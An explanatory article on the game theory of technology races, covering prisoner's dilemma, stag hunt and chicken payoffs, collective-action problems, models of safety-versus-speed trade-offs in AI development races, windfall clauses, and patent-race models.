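# Collective action and equilibria among independent developers in a technology race

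## Players, payoffs and equilibrium in a technology race

A technology race is a contest among developers of the same technology, each of which decides for itself how fast to advance. A developer may be a firm, a laboratory, a team or a state. Economists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They also draw on the older theory of collective action, which examines when people who would all gain from a common course actually take it. Developers in a race can fail to take such a course either by rushing a technology that all of them would rather see arrive slowly or by neglecting one that everybody wants.

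### What makes it a race

The developers in a race are independent, meaning that no contract binds them and no authority sets their speed. Each one's reward depends on its position relative to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms, with a firm's profit at any moment given by exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm's profit therefore rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Each developer's choices also affect others in ways that nobody pays for. They may take a rival's customers, give the rival an idea for free, or cause a disaster, meaning a harm to every developer, whoever caused it.

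Some writers also require a race to have a goal state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, hold that this state must be clearly defined, and remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Their goal state is an artificial intelligence strong enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no goal state and keep earning profits while the two capabilities rise. A broader definition of a race covers both cases and requires only that developers benefit from being ahead.

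Racing here means advancing as fast as possible, whatever the risk. Pausing means halting with the option to resume. Real developers can also advance no faster than safety knowledge does, or stop for good, but two options are enough to show how the incentives work.

### One race, three games

Two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's choice. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race or both pause, each gets 5. A disaster can happen only if someone races, and it leaves both developers with nothing, so every payoff is multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens.

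Suppose first that the risk of disaster is 0.2, whether one developer races or both do. The expected payoff then falls from 10 to 8 for a lone racer, from 2 to 1.6 for its paused rival, and from 5 to 4 for each developer when both race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first. Bold type marks a best response, the choice that gives a developer the highest payoff given what the other does.

| Risk 0.2 | B pauses | B races |
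|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | 1.6, **8** |
| **A races** | **8**, 1.6 | **4**, **4** |

If B pauses, A gets 8 by racing and 5 by pausing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1.6 by pausing. Racing is therefore A's best response whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Only the cell where both race has two bold numbers. It is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both developers would be better off if both paused, because each would get 5 instead of 4.

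Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Trust does not help, because A would race even more willingly if it were certain that B would pause.

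Now raise the risk to 0.6, again the same for one racer or two.

| Risk 0.6 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | **5**, **5** | 0.8, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0.8 | **2**, **2** |

Racing while the rival pauses now yields 4, less than the 5 from pausing together. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding 2 rather than 0.8, because the danger exists either way and pausing only gives up market share. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can desert the other for a hare. The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk exceeds 0.5, the level at which the lone racer's payoff of 10 shrinks to the 5 available from pausing together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same divide in a fuller model. When risk is low relative to the profit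 from further development, competition is the problem, because a firm continues whatever its rival does. When risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, so the firms face a coordination problem.

A stag hunt has two equilibria, and the outcome depends on how confident each developer is that the other will pause. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to race or pause expects 3 from racing and 2.9 from pausing, so it races. Game theorists therefore call racing the risk-dominant equilibrium. Pausing has the higher expected payoff only if the developer puts the chance that its rival pauses above about 55 percent. So even at a disaster risk of 0.6, two developers who both prefer the joint pause can end up racing because each doubts that the other will pause.

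The third game arises when a second racer greatly increases the risk, for example from 0.2 to 0.75.

| Risk 0.2 or 0.75 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | **1.6**, **8** |
| **A races** | **8**, **1.6** | 1.25, 1.25 |

Each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other. Racing yields 8 against a paused rival, but against a racing rival it yields only 1.25, while pausing yields 1.6. This is the game of chicken, named for the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has two equilibria in which one developer races and the other pauses, but the payoffs don't determine which one races. In a third equilibrium, both developers choose at random, each racing about nine times in ten. Disaster then follows about 64 percent of the time, and each developer's expected payoff is slightly less than 2.

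These tables assume that racing together and pausing together give the same payoff before risk is counted. In many technologies, however, joint progress makes every developer richer. If both got 6 by racing together, then at a shared risk of 0.1 each would expect 5.4, more than the 5 from a joint pause, and racing would be both dominant and best for both. That game is called deadlock, and it presents no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind, giving each player 2 per round when both develop unsafely and 1 when both develop safely. Joint safety becomes better over the whole race only because of the private risk, a loss that falls on the developer who took it, and only once the maximum private risk exceeds about 13 percent.

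### Which game is it?

A verbal description alone rarely settles which game applies. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 AI risks that involve several actors to six standard two-player games, and each risk fitted three of them on average. They had told the model to be generous, which inflated the average, but the ambiguity is real. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with an example. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor paused too. That preference holds in all three tables, since 5 is greater than 4, 2 and 1.25. The games differ in whether a developer would stay paused once its rivals had paused, which can't be determined from the remarks.

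Lowering the payoffs for racing does not necessarily remove the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, joint restraint gives each side 3, joint racing gives each side 2, and a lone abstainer gets 0. They argue that catastrophic risk lowers the payoff for joint racing to 1, and that doubt about whether a winner would dominate lowers the lone racer's payoff to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is correct for strict dominance. But racing still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak dominance. Their case depends on a further claim, which they defend, that one side's restraint makes the other side less likely to race.

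Developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A estimates it at 0.2 and B at 0.6. Racing is A's dominant strategy. B would pause if A did, but it knows that A will race, so its best response is to race too. A's low estimate is enough to make both developers race, although both would prefer a joint pause.

### Stable, coordinated and good

An equilibrium is a stable outcome, one in which no developer would gain by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. The word doesn't imply that the outcome is good or that the developers have reached an understanding, though people often use it that way. An outcome is coordinated if the developers reach it by fitting their choices to what each expects of the others. Whether an outcome is good is a separate question, and the answer may differ between the developers and everyone else.

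In the prisoner's dilemma, joint racing is stable and bad for both developers, and it requires no coordination because neither has to guess what the other will do. Joint racing is also stable in the stag hunt, but there each developer races because it expects the other to. Joint pausing gives the pair the highest combined payoff in all three tables, 10, but it is stable only in the stag hunt. In chicken, the stable outcomes require awkward coordination because one developer has to accept 1.6 while the other gets 8.

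The tables leave out everyone except the developers. In a disaster, a developer loses only its own profits, however many other people are harmed. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the wider loss into account. Restraint can also harm outsiders. If the technology is harmless and useful, a stable, well-coordinated pause improves the developers' margins while people who want the product have to wait longer for it.

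Players may never reach an equilibrium, even one that would be stable. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash pointed out to them at the time that repetition changes the incentives. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomize their choices, but *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule for adjusting strategies that meets a few minimal conditions leads players to one in every game.

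### Choices that unfold over time

Races last for years and developers watch one another, so the order of moves matters, and some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a developer would not carry out. Suppose that in the earlier chicken table A chooses first, B sees the choice, and B has announced that it will race no matter what. If A believes this, A pauses and gets 1.6 rather than 1.25, while B gets 8. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing its strategy alone. But if A races anyway, B will back down, because pausing gives it 1.6 and racing gives it only 1.25.

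A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases because its threats and promises must still be worth carrying out at every later point. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates the idea with entry deterrence, where an established firm tries to keep a newcomer out of its market. In the chicken example, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that A races and B gives way.

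In the stag hunt, one developer can bring about a joint pause by visibly pausing first. If A pauses and B can see it, B's best response is to pause too, and both get 5. A can work this out in advance, so the joint pause requires no trust. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, visibility doesn't help, because B races whatever A does.

In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, each developer's strategy depends only on the current state of the race, and no developer can gain by changing its strategy alone, whatever that state is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, the level of capability up to which development carries no risk. A firm is not playing a Markov strategy if it races because its rival cheated last year but would not race in the same state if nobody had cheated. This restriction makes long races tractable,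 but it rules out the punishments and rewards for past behavior that can support cooperation in repeated play.

The value of a payoff also depends on time, because discounting counts later profits for less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a profit of 1 ten years from now counts as about 0.61 today. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of getting through T years unharmed is exp(−hT). Over ten years, a hazard rate of about 2.2 percent a year gives the risk of 0.2 in the first table, and about 9 percent a year gives 0.6.

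A constant hazard rate h, the yearly risk of a disaster that ends all profit, adds to a developer's discount rate r. A profit of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/r without the hazard and 1/(r + h) with it. If both rates are 5 percent, the hazard cuts the value from 20 to 10. An impatient developer has less to lose from a disaster because it already places less value on future profits. A low discount rate therefore favours restraint, other things equal. The important difference between the two rates is that rivals can raise a developer's hazard rate but not its discount rate.

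### Why numbers matter

Two developers can at least watch each other, but a large group faces a different difficulty, of which the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson disputed the belief that people with a common interest will naturally act on it. He considered public goods, which everyone in a group can enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. Each member bears the full burden of its own contribution but receives only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to free ride, that is, to leave the contributing to others. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit is tiny and nobody notices who fails to contribute. Large groups therefore provide too little of what would benefit all their members, unless they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that members receive individually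 according to whether they contribute.

A standard laboratory game shows how the incentive to contribute shrinks as a group grows. Each player starts with 10 and may put it into a common pot, which the organiser triples and splits equally among all players. A contribution of 10 returns 15 to its giver in a group of two, 6 in a group of five and 1 in a group of thirty. Giving is therefore profitable only in the group of two, although all thirty players would finish with 30 instead of 10 if everyone gave. Olson allowed for exceptions in small groups, where one member may value the good enough to provide all of it alone while the rest free ride. The developer that gives way in chicken is in roughly that position, because it pauses in its own interest and its rival gets both the lower risk and the lead.

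The effect of group size is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brennan and Brooks argue that in realistic cases the temptation to free ride grows with the number of others already contributing, regardless of the group's size, because each further contribution adds less. Safety from disaster also benefits each developer in full, unlike a sum of money split among them. If ten developers escape a disaster, each keeps its whole business.

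Having more developers also makes a pause harder to achieve. If the danger depends on the frontier, the capability of the most advanced developer, then one developer's pause does not improve safety while any other keeps racing at the front. In a ten-developer version of the stag hunt, with the same payoffs and a pause that works only if all ten join, each developer must still believe the chance of success is above 55 percent before joining. If the other nine decide independently, each developer must be about 93 percent confident that any given one of them will join.

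Olson's reasoning predicts failure in two directions, depending on what the public good is. When the public good is restraint, developers supply too little of it and the technology moves too fast. Business stealing, the part of a developer's gain that is a rival's loss, speeds it up further. In the worked example, before accounting for any risk, a developer that breaks a joint pause gains 5, of which 3 is its rival's loss. It would give up as much as 5 to take a step that is worth 2 to the pair.

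When the public good is knowledge, the technology moves too slowly. Research often has spillovers, which are benefits that reach other developers without payment. Suppose a discovery costs 6 and is worth 4 to each of three developers. It would be worth 12 to them together, but none of them will spend 6 to get 4, so each waits for another to go first. The same race can move too fast in some areas and too slowly in others. Developers may rush the capabilities that win customers from one another while waiting for somebody else to do the safety research that would protect them all.

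## One-off models: trading safety for speed

In the tables above, a developer could only race or pause, and the risk of disaster did not depend on how carefully it worked. In most models of dangerous races, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the risk depends on their choices. In the simplest of these models, every developer sets its level of safety once, one developer wins, and the technology either works or causes a disaster.

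### Capability, safety and the lead

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). The paper is about artificial intelligence, but the model fits any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n developers has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0, no precautions at all, and 1, complete safety. The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a developer down. The winner's technology works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care which developer succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's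 success is as bad for it as a disaster.

μ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety. When μ is 10, two developers' capabilities differ by more than 3 on average, while dropping every precaution gains a developer only 1. When μ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on who takes fewer precautions.

Suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing first place, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead exceeds e.

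With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. A leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8, and the risk is 20 percent. Halving enmity lowers the first risk to 80 percent and the second to zero. The most capable developer wins in all of these cases, as it would have if everybody had chosen complete safety, so the competition changes only the chance of disaster.

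Additional developers make this worse by shrinking the leader's average lead. The average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1), so with μ at 1 it falls from a third with two developers to a sixth with five. At full enmity, the average risk rises from 67 to 83 percent. Developers in third place and below never threaten to win, but they add to the risk because a larger field is more likely to put somebody close behind the leader.

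### What developers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for developers who don't know anyone's capability, including their own. All developers then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a developer's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the races the developer would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so developers choose that level, or complete safety if it exceeds 1.

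A developer that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest developers take the largest risks. The table gives the average risk of disaster from the formulas in five cases.

| μ | Enmity | Developers | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
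| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In the top row, a developer that knows nothing and cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, which is too little to justify the added danger. Once the capabilities are public, the two developers learn in three cases out of four that the gap between them is smaller than 1. The runner-up could then win by reducing its safety, so the leader has to give up some safety to prevent this. In the remaining case, the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe, but it would have been just as safe without the information.

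The bottom row shows that public capabilities can be safer than private ones when enmity is low and skimping on safety greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Under those conditions, a developer that knows only its own modest capability skimps on safety even when no rival is close. Private information also produces an exception to the rule that more developers mean more danger. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because the winner is less likely to have low capability.

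Armstrong and colleagues admit that it sounds strange for developers not to know their own capability, but they thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Competitors that publish test results for each new product are closer to the case in the last column.

### When the better developer can lose

In this model, the developer with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022, an early version of a 2024 article) shows how much this assumption matters. It models two developers and adds a parameter for decisiveness, which governs how reliably the better score wins. In a common form of such a contest, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 2 and a 99 percent chance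 when it is 50. The Armstrong model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite.

More decisive races are at least as dangerous under most of the parameter values tested, because cutting corners brings a surer reward. Developers compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. In a very decisive race, the second effect is larger, so public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a noisier race, private capabilities are more dangerous, because a weak developer has a better chance of winning and keeps taking risks if it doesn't know where it stands. When capabilities are public, all developers except close rivals respond to the noise by spending more on safety.

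So the Armstrong result does not support secrecy in general. Emery and colleagues give a case where not knowing a rival's progress made haste more likely. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to uncertainty about how far Germany had got.

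They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk rises the more the loser's precautions matter, because losers tend to be the weaker developers, who take fewer precautions. And when safety depends on the sum of everyone's precautions, each developer can free ride on the others.

### Races that are not worth winning

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers cannot stay out of the race and no payoff falls below zero, so the model cannot show whether a developer would join a race it wished nobody had started. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses that case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each developer in the paper's model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first,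 and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the developer down. If the same total resources are spread over more developers, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom when AGI arrives increases.

They also find a critical market size above which achieving AGI goes from having positive to negative expected value for a developer, yet the developers still race. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 10 if doom is avoided, the others gain nothing, and everyone loses 30 if doom occurs. If p is the risk of doom, achieving AGI is worth 10(1 − p) − 30p, which is negative once p exceeds 25 percent. If two developers would run a risk of 20 percent and five a risk of 40 percent, success is worth 2 in the race of two and −6 in the race of five. But a developer in the larger race expects −12 if somebody else succeeds, because it faces the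 same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. It therefore prefers to win the race, though it would rather nobody built AGI, which would leave it with 0.

Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy: a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how the head of a company can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions on it. It would also explain why companies ask for regulation, since a common rule relieves each company of pressure from the others.

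Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. In a market with fewer developers than that, extra resources can make the outcome safer because developers spend some of them on safety. Limits on computing power, which many proposals treat as a safety measure in any market, could therefore increase the risk in a small one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, treating development as an investment that a company can make now or later. It calls the conditions under which developers hurry despite an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Part of that growth may be arithmetic, because a worse catastrophe turns more investments into expected losses. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the larger loss doesn't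 deter anyone. This claim depends on the assumption that the follower is certain to be doomed, so a developer has nothing to lose by accepting any risk to be first.

### The prize and the shared danger

Developers race partly because speed improves their chance of the prize and partly because each bears only a fraction of the danger that its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure these two incentives separately. In the model, three developers each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the worked scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe on the way is 75 percent. If all three used the single share that maximises their joint payoff, the period would lengthen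 to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

Removing the contest for the prize, while each developer still ignores the danger to the others, closes more than 90 percent of that gap in risk. The contest explains less of the gap if the calculation removes the ignored danger first. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

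These shares depend on the assumed scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the contest so that the developers would choose the assumed speed. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the ignored danger explain why a developer would reject a month of delay that lowered the hazard by only 0.0075, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be if developers race that fast under those conditions, but it gives no independent evidence that they do. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed speed.

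The effect of one developer holding back is less settled. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a developer can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course, and UChicago Harris adds that its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. With a different prize structure, they may not slow down at all. Both results assume that rivals already believe the commitment. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions about what developers can observe and how they coordinate over time do not arise in a one-off race like the Armstrong model.

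### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of the debate about AI policy depends on whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma, where a joint pause needs enforcement, or a stag hunt, where it needs only trust.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. The countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in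 which China and the United States would both grow fastest by cooperating, yet each sabotages the other. Later versions add breakthrough weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, which make matters worse, but accumulating risks to everyone's survival could create conditions for cooperation.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes this case for anyone who takes catastrophe seriously. Let W be the value of winning and D the harm from catastrophe, both measured against a world where nobody builds the technology, and let p be the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. A developer that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. When p exceeds W/(W + D), this amount is negative, so a developer will hold back if its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt. That threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times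 as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The harm a developer would suffer by losing also affects whether a pause comes about. It does not enter this formula because a developer that builds alone cannot lose to anyone. With W = 1, D = 9 and a risk of 20 percent, if the harm from losing is 1, a developer does better to pause when it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If the harm is 5, that threshold rises to 71 percent. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but the greater harm makes a pause much harder to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to take only the order of the payoffs in their tables seriously. The order is enough to identify the game, but how much a developer must trust its rival to pause depends on the size of the payoffs.

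The values of W and D are also open to dispute. Someone who thinks advanced AI would save them from ageing and death may value winning almost as much as they fear catastrophe, which would move the dividing line back towards 50 percent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller case that states could want a moratorium out of self-interest. Its model has four variables. The capability gap Δ is the leading state's lead over the other. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. Technological uncertainty σ is how much the winner depends on chance. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15,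 while a state that pauses has no risk of causing one.

When two states are equally capable and the risk r is 0.15, a joint pause is stable if C is at least (W/2r)(1 − exp(−r/σ)) − 1. A state pauses even while its rival races if C is at least (W(1 − r)/2r)(exp(r/σ) − 1) − 1.

| Uncertainty σ | Winner's advantage W | A joint pause is stable above | Each state pauses regardless above |
|---|---|---|---|
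| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they put the cost of catastrophe below 1.6 times the value of victory. From 1.6 to 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 they both pause even without trust. More uncertainty about who would win, or a smaller prize, lowers both thresholds. These thresholds assume a 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. With a 5 percent risk, the first threshold in the top row rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

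When one state is more capable than the other, the weaker one may race while the leader pauses, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, with σ at 0.1, W at 1 and C at 2. The weaker state wins 12 percent of the time if both pause and 38 percent if only it races, which makes racing worth the danger to it. The leader still pauses because it has much to protect. Subversion arises because the weaker state can get lucky, whereas in the Armstrong model a sufficiently large lead makes the race safe by putting victory out of the weaker side's reach.

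The pause in their model is also unusually attractive. When both states pause, one still wins the technology and the full prize, and the risk of losing control disappears. This is closer to a perfectly safe race than to a moratorium. A real pause would delay the prize and might leave some of the risk in place, so states would have to consider a catastrophe worse before they accepted a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived severity of a catastrophe is rising, and cite expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't measure C, which is how bad governments consider a catastrophe relative to the value of victory.

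The two sides of this dispute partly agree. Abraham and colleagues expect cooperation to become more stable as the perceived costs grow, and the essay accepts that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low enough. They disagree about how large the danger is and how it compares with defeat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disagrees more deeply because it treats losing the race as catastrophic in itself, so a greater danger gives no reason to stop.

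### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety: they trust others to cooperate, they gain a lot from joint cooperation, they lose little if others fail to reciprocate, they gain little from exploiting a cooperative rival, and they would all suffer badly if nobody cooperated. In the stag hunt of the previous section, a developer had to be about 55 percent confident that its rival would pause before it would pause too. Raising the payoff for pausing alone from 0.8 to 1.5 lowers that threshold to 33 percent. A developer that cannot make its rivals more trustworthy may still be able to reduce how much it loses if they don't cooperate.

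A windfall clause can narrow the gap between winning and losing. Developers that sign it promise to give a large part of any extraordinary profit to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the Armstrong model by having the winner give away a share τ of the prize. Developers regard a donation as d times as bad as a disaster, so d is 0 if they value the causes as highly as their own profit.

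A safe victory is now worth 1 − τd to the winner. The losers value the donation as much as the winner does, so winning and losing differ only in the part the winner keeps, and the gap in value between them shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Enmity relative to the value of victory falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number.

Suppose enmity is 1, developers pledge half the prize, and d is 0.4. Effective enmity is then 0.625. A leader that is 0.1 ahead raises its safety only from 0.1 to 0.16, but one that is 0.8 ahead now chooses complete safety. With two developers and μ at 2, the average risk of disaster across all capabilities falls from 42 to 28 percent. If both developers pledge the whole prize, neither gains by beating the other, so both choose complete safety. Each then expects a payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.29 in the original race. In this example,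 a full pledge makes both better off as long as d is below about 0.71.

The clause benefits developers most when the race is most dangerous, and Bova and colleagues find that developers rarely want to withdraw once they learn one another's capabilities. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor has joined, because a developer might otherwise let the others sign and benefit from a safer race whether or not it signs. The clause may still be hard to enforce, since a company that has just won the most valuable technology in the world may have the power to disrupt legal proceedings over its promise. If its rivals expect this beforehand, the clause does nothing to slow them down.

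## Patent races and shared research: going too fast or too slow

Developers can advance a technology too fast or too slowly even when it poses no danger. They spend too much on research if success mainly means beating a rival to a prize, and too little if the results mostly benefit others. Economists have studied both errors since at least the 1960s, overspending mainly in patent races, where the first inventor takes most or all of the reward, and underspending in research whose results other developers can use.

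### Two opposite examples

In a Tullock contest, each developer's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending. If the prize is 100 and two developers each spend 25, spending one more unit would raise a developer's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth about 1, which is what the unit costs, so neither can gain by changing its spending. With ten developers, the same reasoning gives 9 each. Going from two developers to ten therefore raises total spending from 50 to 90 and lowers each developer's expected profit from 25 to 1. One of them would have won the 100 even if they had all spent very little, so almost all of the spending is waste for the developers as a group.

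Now suppose that research benefits every developer equally, whoever does it. If total effort is X, each developer gains 2√X, and each unit of effort costs its provider 1. An extra unit is worth 1/√X to a single developer, so nobody adds any once X reaches 1. It is worth n/√X to all n developers together, so the best total for the group is n². Two developers should supply 4 and ten should supply 100, but in both cases they supply 1. If ten developers shared the cost of the best total equally, each would have a net gain of 10. In equilibrium their average net gain is 1.9, the kind of shortfall Olson predicted.

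### Why more rivals can mean more haste

Spending in a Tullock contest affects only who wins, but in a patent race it also makes the invention arrive sooner, so some of it is useful. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) analysed a race in which each developer pays once, at the start. The payment determines the developer's hazard rate, which here is the rate of discovery rather than disaster. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed this model so that developers pay every year until somebody wins.

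In an example with invented numbers, the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and a hazard rate of h costs a developer 300h², so a hazard rate of 20 percent costs 12.

| | One payment at the start (Loury) | A payment every year (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two developers pays | 12 | 5.1 |
| Each of five developers pays | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Average wait with two developers | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
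| Average wait with five developers | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Extra rivals make each developer spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's, although the invention arrives sooner in both. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) attributes the difference to when developers pay. If a developer pays everything at the start, new rivals lower its expected reward but not its expected cost. If it pays yearly until someone wins, new rivals lower both. Reinganum considers yearly payment the more realistic assumption, since real developers can abandon a project once somebody else has the patent.

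In Lee and Wilde's model, each developer spends more when it has more rivals because a place in a crowded race is worth less, so it gives up less by winning. Leaving aside any fixed cost, a developer's expected profit is (Vh − x)/(a + h + r), where V is the prize, x is its yearly spending, h is its own hazard rate, a is its rivals' combined hazard rate and r is the discount rate. In the example, a place in the race is worth 22 to each developer when there are two and about 10 when there are five. A developer that wins today collects 100 but gives up its place, so winning improves its position by 78 when it has one rival and by about 90 when it has four.

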